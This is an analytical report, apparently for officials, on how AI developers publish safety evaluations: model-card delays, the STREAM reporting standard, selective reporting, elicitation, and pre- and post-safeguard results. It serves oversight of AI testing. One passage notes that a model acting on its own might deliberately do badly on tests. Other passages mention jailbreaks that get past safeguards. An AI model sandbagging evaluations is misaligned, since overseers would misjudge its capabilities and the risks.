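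At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but the pledge set no deadline and allowed companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* therefore claims that the late model card broke only the spirit of a promise to assess risks before deployment. Its stronger complaint concerns a promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessments. Reporters asked Google in April whether the British institute had tested the model, and the company did not answer until August. PauseAI campaigns for regulation and has an interest in interpreting Google's conduct harshly, but the press reports and Google's card support its dates.

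Google has since split its reporting into two documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a short model card and a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and its website directs readers to such reports for full results. A timeline for a recent Google model therefore needs a date for each document.

### Other delays in 2025

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. TIME found that the company published its safety report 22 days later, the same lag as Google's. OpenAI maintained that it had tested the tool rigorously before release, and it gave the newsletter Transformer some information about the tests on request. That is better than disclosing nothing, but other people can't check a private answer to one journalist.

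It is unclear when xAI published the model card for Grok 4. The company released the model in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025". Yet TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still not released any safety report. xAI may have dated the file and posted it later, or TIME's reporter may have missed it. If the card first appeared on 20 August, the lag was between 20 and 50 days, depending on the day of the July launch. An official shouldn't quote a more exact number without an archived copy, because the date on a document doesn't prove when it became public.

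Developers never publish a card for some models. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because, it argued, the model was "not a frontier model" and its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Tests of GPT-4o had found risks below the company's thresholds, but without a card for GPT-4.1, nobody outside the company could tell whether the newer model had crossed them. A timeline should list such a model as unreported, because leaving it out of an average makes the company look more punctual than it was.

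### Launches in 2026

The table covers nine launches by four developers. A question mark means an official would still need to confirm the date from a launch notice or archived copy before counting days.

| Model | First outside access | First card or report | Publication lag | Outside result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February | 5 February | 0 days | Same day, in the card |
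| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | ? | 19 February | ? | ? |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | ? | 7 April | ? | ? |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | 28 April | 20 days, by the report's date | ? |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | ? | 19 May | ? | ? |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July | 9 July | 0 days, by the report's date | ? |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 September | 2 September | 0 days | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | ? | ? | 28 September, after 25 days |
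| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | 13 October | Up to 13 days | ? |

The dates for Google's model cards come from its public list, so each could be the date of a revision. The launch dates for its two September models come from two technology news sites, iClarified and 9to5Google. The date for Grok 4.20 is the one on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Another outside tester may have published something on GPT-6 Astra before the British results appeared.

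Muse Spark has the longest apparent lag between launch and card. On launch day, Meta described its safety framework and a safety report for the model in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), but the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. Either the full report came out 20 days after the launch, or Meta published an earlier edition and replaced it. Meta announced the release of the next version in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) itself. The timing matters because Meta found that, in some areas, Muse Spark 1.1 reached its "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, so the release depended on the safeguards that the report describes.

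Gemini 4 Argon is harder to judge. Google announced it on 30 September with restricted access, and its card is dated 13 October. The lag could be as long as 13 days if the first users were customers, but it may be zero if they were only testing the model. Anthropic's Mythos presents the same difficulty over a longer period. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic first said it would not release Mythos publicly because it was too good at finding software flaws, then released a version several months later. An official who started counting at the public release would miss any use by selected customers in between.

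The table can't show whether the 2026 laws shortened lags. California's law was in force for all nine launches, and three of the five lags that can be calculated are zero, but same-day reports were already common in 2025. TIME mentions GPT-5 as an example, and OpenAI had published a report on o3 and o4-mini by the day after their release. The two longer lags don't prove that anyone broke the law. Meta's launch-day post may have contained the summaries that California requires, and Argon's first users may have been testers. A fair test would compare every launch by the same developers in 2025 and 2026, using archived copies and counting the models that never got a card.

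### Lag and the pace of releases

Whether 22 days is a long time depends on how quickly companies replace their models. Epoch AI, a research group, ranks models on an index that combines many capability benchmarks, and found that the leading model holds first place for a median of about seven weeks. A lag of 22 days is about 45% of that period, and 34 days is about 70%. By the time outsiders have read the card and asked questions, another model may have taken the lead.

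Smaller updates come faster still. Google's model cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, 23 and 20 days apart. If those dates are close to the launches, a card published 22 days late would have appeared at about the time Google released the next version.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If building gets faster while checking does not, the company is either checking less or releasing models before the checks are complete. No law requires these numbers, but an official can instead compare the time between a company's releases with its publication lags. This is only a rough substitute, because a company may test for months before release and still publish late, or publish on time after hardly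 testing.

### What a lag costs

The main problem with the delay is that people outside the company can't tell whether it tested the model. Transformer made this point a few days after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was advertising a better model. Without a model card, nobody outside Google knew whether its model posed the same risk. Google's tests later showed that the model had not reached the company's own threshold for such weapons, so the public was probably not in much danger from them. But users had to rely on Google's word in the weeks before the results came out.

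When the card and the model come out together, the lag is zero, but there is still no time to scrutinize the results before people can use the model. That requires earlier publication or a tester with access before release. Google's late sharing with the British institute is therefore more serious than it may first appear, because a test that begins after release can still lead to better safeguards but can't affect the decision to release.

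Delay is most harmful for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. If a late test shows that a hosted model like Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous, the developer can tighten its filters or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall weights that people have already copied, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Test results for an open-weight model should therefore be public before its weights are, and officials have good reason to treat even a short lag as serious.

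Late results are also more likely to describe a model that users no longer have. Google published specific test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 28 April 2025. The next version is labelled "05-06", for 6 May, so the results described the current model for little more than a week. When Google updated the card on 9 May, it had rerun only some of its cyber tests on the new version. The new version solved 22 of the 48 challenges on the main cyber benchmark and its predecessor solved 21, so the old results were still a fair guide in that area. For biology, AI research and deception, Google relied on the March model's results. It argued that if a model hasn't reached an alert threshold, its successor is unlikely to reach the capability threshold above it. That argument is reasonable for a small update, but it gets weaker with each further version that goes untested.

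### When delay is justified

One good reason for companies to take time over publication is accuracy, since a company that rushes may publish wrong numbers and officials may act on them. In the 9 May revision, Google corrected its results on automating AI research after recalculating them using the method of METR, the evaluator that designed the test. It also replaced its results on deception after improving those tests.

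This is a good reason to let companies correct their reports, but a weak reason to publish nothing. Google's corrections did not change its conclusion that the model was below every threshold, and the earlier card left readers better informed than they had been without one. If a result is too uncertain to publish, it is hard to see how the company could rely on it to release the model.

The need to fix security flaws is a stronger reason for a short delay. If red-teamers find a universal jailbreak, publishing the method before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, warned in 2025 that even making developers share red-team results with the government could "inadvertently create significant security risks", Transformer reported. But *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), a paper on software security, argues that disclosure usually helps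 defenders much more than attackers. The paper is about documents that describe how someone might attack a product, and it recommends disclosure only where the benefits exceed the risk and effort.

Their argument applies fairly well to cyber safeguards, which developers can repair once someone reports a flaw, but poorly to biology, where a dangerous method may have no quick fix. It doesn't support withholding a whole card in either field. A developer can report on launch day that testers found a jailbreak, how long they took and how often it worked, and keep the method private until it has a fix.

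Companies also want to keep hazardous details out of public reports. In one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises to publish evaluation results "with care taken to minimize information hazards". The concern is legitimate, but delaying a report doesn't address it, because instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous 22 days after a launch as on launch day. A company worried about such details should leave them out and publish the rest on time, as California's rules on redaction allow.

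A strict deadline could lead companies to publish less information in order to meet it. Kahn and Nolan found that Meta's model card for Llama 4, another spring 2025 model, was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An official who ranked developers only by delay would reward a company for publishing a nearly empty report on time.

A company that needs more time can also delay releasing the model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits that users set, its head of safety systems told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Such a delay is expensive for the company and makes customers wait for a better model. But it places the burden of unfinished work on the developer instead of leaving users with the risk, as a late report does.

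If only some tests are unfinished, a developer could publish a card on launch day that lists them, gives a date for each and explains why it thinks release is safe without them. It could then add the results in dated revisions and keep the old versions online. Officials would see what evidence the company had when it decided to release the model, and would know when to ask for the rest.

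## Checking whether a report says enough to be tested

A system card published on launch day can contain nothing that outsiders can check. Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 40% on a biology test. A reader can't tell how hard the questions were, how much effort the testers put in, or whether a working biologist would have scored 20% or 80%. An official should look for these details before deciding whether the result is reassuring, because a low score on an undescribed test is poor evidence of safety.

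The most detailed checklist for this is STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are scored tests with set questions or tasks. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories, and some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns partial credit for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and full credit for giving further details. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that a reader could look up in someone else's paper.

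STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get full marks for a complete description of a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the marks to judge whether a model is safe.

### What an omission can hide

Under threat relevance, a developer should state who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might want and which ability the test measures. It should also say what score would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability and when it chose that score, and give an example question with an answer. Without these details, a reader can't tell how relevant the test is to the danger. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, includes a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons but shows none of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points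 out that the questions could require simple recall or complex planning, and a high score would mean something quite different in each case.

A report that omits details of how a test was constructed (the number of questions, the form of the answers, the answer key and the marking) can hide how easy the test was. In its report on o3, OpenAI said that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. A rigid answer key may also reject correct answers and make a model look safer than it is.

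The developer must report how it elicited the model's capabilities, including the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or reached a computing limit. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards, because turning them off does not always raise scores. They note that o1 scored higher with its safeguards on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals had also damaged its performance.

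When reporting a model's performance, the developer should give a margin of error and the number of runs along with the average score. It should often give the best score too, because a model that usually fails may occasionally produce a dangerous answer. STREAM also requires the developer to describe any tests under other conditions and, for full credit, to say whether the published score was the highest it obtained. A developer that falsely said it was the highest could break California's ban on misleading statements, but if the developer said nothing, an official would have much less to act on.

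Baselines show whether a score is high by human standards. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is rough for the virology test, because the experts took a harder version than the model did. A poor baseline can exaggerate the danger, because experts with too little time or motivation will score badly. STREAM therefore covers how the developer recruited the experts, how long they had and what they could look up.

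The criteria on interpretation apply once to the whole report. The developer should state its conclusion, what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating, how much the model might soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the developer changed its standard for a higher risk rating after seeing the scores or rushed the review.

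The first version of STREAM does not cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, although McCaslin and colleagues offer some advice on uplift studies after interviewing people who run them. An official reading an uplift study should check whether the comparison group used AI tools at home or saw AI answers in their web searches, because the study may then understate how much the model helps. The official should also check who took part, because a company's own employees may be more technically skilled than many likely attackers.

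### One benchmark, marked item by item

TroubleshootingBench, a test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, measures whether a model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures that depend on hands-on experience. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They then added realistic errors and described how the experiment failed.

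The table applies STREAM's rules only to the text of the card's introduction and biology section. An official would also check the charts and later sections, because STREAM allows some details to appear anywhere in a report.

| Criterion | Mark | Deciding passage |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Absent | OpenAI names the ability but no type of attacker or weapon |
| Meaning of the score | Partly met | 36.4% is "an indicative threshold", but OpenAI doesn't explain when it chose this or what follows from passing it |
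| Example question and answer | Absent | One kind of error, "improper homogenization technique", but no question |
| Number of questions | Met | 52 protocols with three questions each, or 156 questions |
| Answer format and scoring | Partly met | "Short-answer", with no scoring rule |
| Answer key and quality checks | Partly met | Scientists with doctorates in named fields wrote the questions, and the "independent expert review" has no description |
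| Grading (three criteria) | Absent | No statement of whether people or a model marked the answers |
| Model version | Absent | No statement of whether the tested version was the released one |
| Safeguards during the test | Absent | Refusals were below 4%, but OpenAI doesn't state whether testers tried to get past the safeguards |
| Elicitation methods | Absent | No prompts, tools or number of attempts |
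| Model's score | At least partly met | A chart, and a statement that the model "scores similarly" to two others |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Absent | Neither is in the text |
| Other test conditions | Absent | No other conditions, and no confirmation that this was the highest score |
| Human sample | Absent | "12 independent PhD experts", without their fields |
| Human scores | Partly met | Only the 80th percentile, without a margin of error |
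| Human test conditions | Absent | No time limit or permitted resources |
| Overall conclusion | Partly met | OpenAI treats the model as High and keeps its safeguards, but doesn't explain how much this test counted |
| Contrary evidence, forecast, review time and disagreements (four criteria) | Absent | None of these is in the biology section |

Of the 23 criteria that apply, OpenAI fully meets one and at least partly meets six more. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. An official learns little from a failure to meet such a high standard, so the specific gaps are more useful than the number of criteria met.

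The most serious gaps concern how the answers were marked and who the experts were. A lenient marker would give the short answers higher scores than a strict one. OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, so it depends on two or three people near the top. Without knowing the experts' fields or how long they had, a reader can't tell whether 36.4% is a demanding standard. These gaps matter less for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI was already treating it as High in biology. If OpenAI had used the test to claim that the model was below High, they would have seriously weakened its case.

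Some of the marks are harsh. OpenAI disclosed the number of experts and their doctorates but gets no credit for the human sample, because STREAM gives partial credit only when a report meets every minimum requirement. The refusal rate OpenAI reported is also useful but earns no credit by itself. Another reader could reasonably mark the answer key as absent, since OpenAI does not identify the scientists' employers. An official should therefore record the passage that decided each mark, so that the developer can see the reason and point out anything the official missed.

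OpenAI could probably fill several of these gaps in a sentence or two, because it gave similar details for another test in the same card. That test used questions on published laboratory protocols, and OpenAI reported that the experts each had more than a year of laboratory experience and that the model could not browse the web. It also gave the experts' consensus score, 54%, alongside their median. For a third test, 350 virology questions, OpenAI compared its models' scores with a median expert score of 22.1%. It called the test multiple-choice but did not specify the format in which the models and the experts answered. Given the o3 case, an official should ask whether both used the same one.

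### How three developers' reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two analysts usually marked each test separately, and all three authors then settled the differences. Only one analyst did the first marking of Google's report, because time was short. Reed and colleagues sent their marks to the companies and considered objections before finalising them.

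No report came close to meeting all the criteria. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its laboratory protocol test but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Between them, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each could improve considerably by copying the others.

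None of the companies met the remaining seven. None showed an example question, described its elicitation in full or specified what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it did not say how the results would combine into a higher risk rating.

These scores are probably higher than typical industry reports would have earned, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. They also used the 27 June version of Google's report, which came out three months after the model. However, they helped write the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some marks. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed, so the 2025 scores are no substitute for reading a 2026 card.

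Broader ratings are harder to check. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated the detail of Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting as high and Google DeepMind's as moderate, and found no such reporting from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It credited Google with some human baselines, but Reed and colleagues found none for the benchmarks. The two groups may have read different versions of the card or counted different tests, and a one-word rating does not help an official find out which.

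### Selective reporting

STREAM can't reveal a test that a developer left out. If a company runs ten tests and publishes six, STREAM scores only those six, and leaving out a poorly documented test could raise the company's average. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. The AI cases they cite concern ordinary performance benchmarks, on which companies have tried several variants of a model or compared it with rivals' outdated scores. A company wants to publish its highest score on those benchmarks, but it may prefer to publish its lowest on a dangerous-capability test.

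A developer can justifiably leave results out of a report if it discloses what it omitted and why. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI stopped reporting school- and college-level hacking exercises because its models had become too capable for them to be informative. It also said that technical problems had kept it from running six of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers can calculate that the model, which scored 90% on the other 34, would have scored between about 77% and 92% on the full set.

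Another problem is that developers may test a different version of a model from the one they release. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it relied on results from its March model for some risks. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that Anthropic had run its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further to make a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) leaves out that model's results for capabilities outside biology because OpenAI considered them "comparable" to GPT-5.5's.

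OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5 only to vetted organisations, which limits the risk, but an official should still ask how OpenAI knows that the models are comparable. It may have run cyber tests on both, or it may have inferred this from how it trained the new one. For biology tests, STREAM accepts even a brief description of how the tested and released versions differ, so a word like "comparable" might be enough. Scores for both models on the same test would be much better evidence.

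Developers also change their benchmarks between reports. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warned that its graders, datasets and evaluations change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new results directly with scores in older system cards. The warning accompanied tests of prohibited content, but the problem applies equally to biology and cyber evaluations, where an apparent fall in capability may mean only that the developer made the test harder.

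Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, offer a way to find such problems. After reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations, they built a public tool that collects published results and flags missing information. Their work suggests these questions for a developer's report:

- Did the developer publish a plan before testing, so that outsiders can compare the planned tests with the reported ones?
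- Are the settings complete enough for someone else to run the test again?
- Does the documentation explain what the test measures and what its limits are?
- Who reported the result, the developer or an independent body?
- If the report compares two scores, did they come from the same model version, questions, scoring rule and settings?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training, and how did the developer check?

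A plan published in advance is the best protection against missing tests, but it seems to be very rare. The tool's field for a link to such a plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. The collection also lacked at least one basic setting, such as how long an answer could be or how much randomness the testers allowed, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries had on average 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' had none.

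Differences in setup may explain some large disagreements between reported scores. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. When more than one organisation had reported a comparable result, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. But only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one source, so readers usually can't compare scores.

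These figures do not show how often system cards omit dangerous-capability results. Most of the collection covers ordinary performance, and the database may be missing settings that developers disclosed in long reports. Reuel and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as evidence of a rigorous test.

### Details that could help an attacker

Some information that would help a reader judge a test could also help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, ways to complete critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

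Redaction can solve part of the problem. In a sample question for STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced but leave in the instruction to give genetic targets, laboratory steps, safety precautions and a way to verify the result. A reader learns nothing usable about the pathogen but can see that the question demands far more than recalling a fact. Publishing one example is also much less likely to spoil a private test than publishing the whole test.

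If even a redacted version would reveal too much, STREAM lets the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. That body then provides a public statement, or attestation, for the developer to include in its report. The developer loses no marks for the omission. Reed and colleagues suggest the same solution for commercially valuable elicitation methods. The outside body would check that the developer had followed best practice and confirm this publicly.

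An outside body's attestation can replace a withheld detail only if the attestation is specific. If a developer won't publish the jailbreaks it used to test a model, a useful attestation would identify the model version, describe what the body examined, and give the body's opinion on whether the attacks were as strong as those a skilled attacker would try. A statement that the body had received the methods would show only that the developer had sent them. Even if the body approved of the methods, it would not be endorsing the developer's conclusion, since it might think the testing was thorough but the model was still too dangerous to release.

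An attestation is also no excuse for leaving out harmless facts. For TroubleshootingBench, security might explain why the example question and some elicitation details are missing. But it is hard to see how it would help an attacker to know the number of runs, the experts' time limit, or whether a person or a model marked the answers.

A private review by one body is also a weaker check than publication. Reed and colleagues argue that a wider group of experts could find flaws that developers and their chosen testers miss, especially when pre-release testing is rushed. The value of an attestation therefore depends on the body's expertise, the time it had and its independence from the developer. Public attestations may be hard to get in the United States, where the federal testing center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

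An attestation does not change a developer's legal duties. California's redaction rules still apply to a withheld detail, even if an outside body has vouched for it.

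## Testing whether the results support the safety claim

A developer can describe its tests fully and still draw a conclusion that the results don't support. An official therefore has to follow the developer's reasoning from the test score to the safety claim and identify its assumptions.

### From a score to a claim

The developer's reasoning starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to cause harm and how. Because testers can't attack a real hospital or make a real weapon, the developer chooses a safer task to stand in for the harmful one. The developer then has the model attempt the task and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the model has the dangerous ability.

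Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a known biological weapon. It gives the model 100 written questions about failed experiments, and the model answers 30 correctly. The developer had decided beforehand to worry only if the model reached 40, the average score of experts. The safety claim follows only if novices are the right people to worry about, rather than trained biologists who would use the model to save time. A model that fails the questions must also be unable to help in other ways, such as planning the project. Thirty must be close to the best score anyone could get from the model. It also isn't obvious that a model scoring below the average expert would be of little use to a novice, so the developer needs a reason to think so.

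Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish assumptions like these and defend them. They name three for existing models: the developer has considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. They think a developer may be able to defend these assumptions when the danger is a human attacker, if its experts understand the attack as well as the attacker would. They are far more doubtful when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route no human had thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

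Claims about future models need further assumptions. Google, for example, relies on its alert thresholds to warn it before a later model becomes dangerous. That works only if the warning signs appear well before the danger and Google tests often enough to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can properly justify assuming this at present, because no method exists for predicting how far ahead of the danger the warning signs will appear.

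Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review each developer's list of assumptions, and regulators to halt development if a developer doesn't supply a list or can't defend it. None of the three state laws requires such a list. A strict halt would probably stop much current development, since they think developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions. But an official can use the list without the halt, by asking the developer to answer each point in writing.

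### What low and high scores can support

A model can score low because it lacks a capability or because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it, so an official needs to know how hard they tried before accepting a low score as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website on AI companies' safety practices, gives several examples of poor elicitation in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). Meta reported low scores on some hacking tests, but other researchers repeated them with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google's score on automating AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts. On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's earlier ones. Anthropic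 cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman complains that it didn't explain why. He acknowledges that he picked out bad cases, so they don't show how often developers make such mistakes.

The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Whether 10% or 65% better reflects the risk depends on the threat. A hacker can often retry with little effort and see at once whether the attack worked, whereas a person following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before finding out. An official should ask why the developer chose its number of attempts and whether staff read the records of the failures, since a real user could easily fix some problems, such as a model giving up early or putting a correct answer in the wrong format.

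If a model scores high on a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer has to explain why the model is still safe. It could reasonably argue that the test is much easier than the real task, that safeguards stop users from getting the same help, or that people can already get equal help from a rival's model. Each argument needs its own evidence, and the developer has to state which ones it is relying on before an official can check them.

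### Whether developers explain their results

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers mostly don't explain how their results support their safety claims. When OpenAI reported on o3 in 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, its threshold for a High rating. o3 did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI considered the test close to its useful limit, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why those scores put o3 just below the threshold, or what score would have put it over.

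He found a similar gap in Anthropic's cybersecurity results for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's key indicators were two sets of network attack exercises. Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones in the first set. For the second set, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three exercises. Anthropic still concluded that it had ruled out dangerous ability.

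Both companies may have been right about their models, even though they argued for their conclusions badly. But an official who relied on their reports would have been trusting the companies' judgment rather than their evidence.

The companies do not seem to have answered the post directly. One reader defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a high score may mean little in real life. This is a plausible reason to discount a high score, but a company that relies on it should state it and offer evidence.

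System cards in 2026 address part of the criticism. OpenAI gave indicative thresholds for its tests in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, and Anthropic now states which scores it considers notable on its automated tests for known biological weapons. But Anthropic has also made its overall conclusions harder to test. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable when a model gets top marks on many of the tests, as Mythos Preview did, but it also means that outsiders cannot use any single score to show that the assessment is wrong.

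### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that an official needs results for a model both with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards matter even for a well-guarded model, because an attacker might find a jailbreak, retrain the model or steal its weights. The table shows what they think each combination of results implies.

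| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find no dangerous ability | Probably safe to offer, even with open weights | May be safe to offer, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
| Tests find dangerous ability | May be safe to offer through the company's own service, but not with open weights | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the company improves the safeguards |

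To show how this works, researchers tested four models from 2024. They lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test relevant knowledge but are mild enough that models seldom refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests an attacker might make and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while the other three models each complied with 10–15%.

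An official with only the knowledge scores would have treated o1 and GPT-4o alike, and one with only the refusal rates would have treated o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro alike. The conclusions also depend on the thresholds. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues set them at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance and called both figures arbitrary. At a knowledge threshold of 80%, all four models would have counted as lacking dangerous ability. A low compliance rate is weak evidence that safeguards would stop a determined attacker, so Bowen and colleagues want companies to test separately how easily users can get past them.

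An official checking a claim that a model can't do something harmful should ask for test results both with and without safeguards. A company may object that it needs only one good argument, and that refusals don't matter if the model lacks the capability. For a claim about the current model, this is partly right, because the claim rests on the results without safeguards. But the claim may fail if someone finds a better way to elicit the capability, and only the safeguards would then remain to prevent harm. Refusal rates also show whether the safeguards will work on the next, more capable model.

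Of the company reports that Bowen and colleagues reviewed in early 2025, OpenAI's card for o1 most clearly gave results both with and without safeguards. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, and Anthropic only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude, without defining the term. An official should still check how a 2026 card defines such terms, because refusals can lower a score, as they did for GPT-5.2-Thinking.

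### What a small number of attempts can show

Dangerous-capability tests often involve few tasks or people, so chance can greatly affect the score. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which suits small samples.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
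| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 1 of 3 (Claude Opus 4, medium network challenges) | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| 8 of 15 (GPT-5.2-Codex, emulated networks) | 53% | 27% to 79% |
| 12 of 15 (GPT-5.3-Codex, emulated networks) | 80% | 52% to 96% |

If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate extends up to about 31%. A model with a true success rate of p has a (1 − p)^10 chance of failing ten times in a row. At p = 31%, that chance is about 2.5%, the cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. A model that would succeed almost a third of the time could therefore fail all ten attempts, though this is unlikely. To bring the upper end below 1%, a developer would need about 370 attempts without a success.

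Comparisons between two models are just as uncertain. If one model succeeds three times in ten and its successor six times in ten, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the two were equally able. Such figures are too weak for an official to conclude that the new model is more dangerous, or for the developer to conclude that it isn't. The same problem affects the refusal rates that Bowen and colleagues measured. If a model complied with six of 39 requests, or 15%, the interval would run from about 6% to 31%, so its true rate could easily be above their 20% threshold.

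These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't allow for poor elicitation, a badly chosen task or questions the model saw in training, so the real uncertainty is larger. They also treat the attempts as independent. Ten attempts at one task show how reliably the model does that task, but little about how it would do on others.

### A trial in a real laboratory

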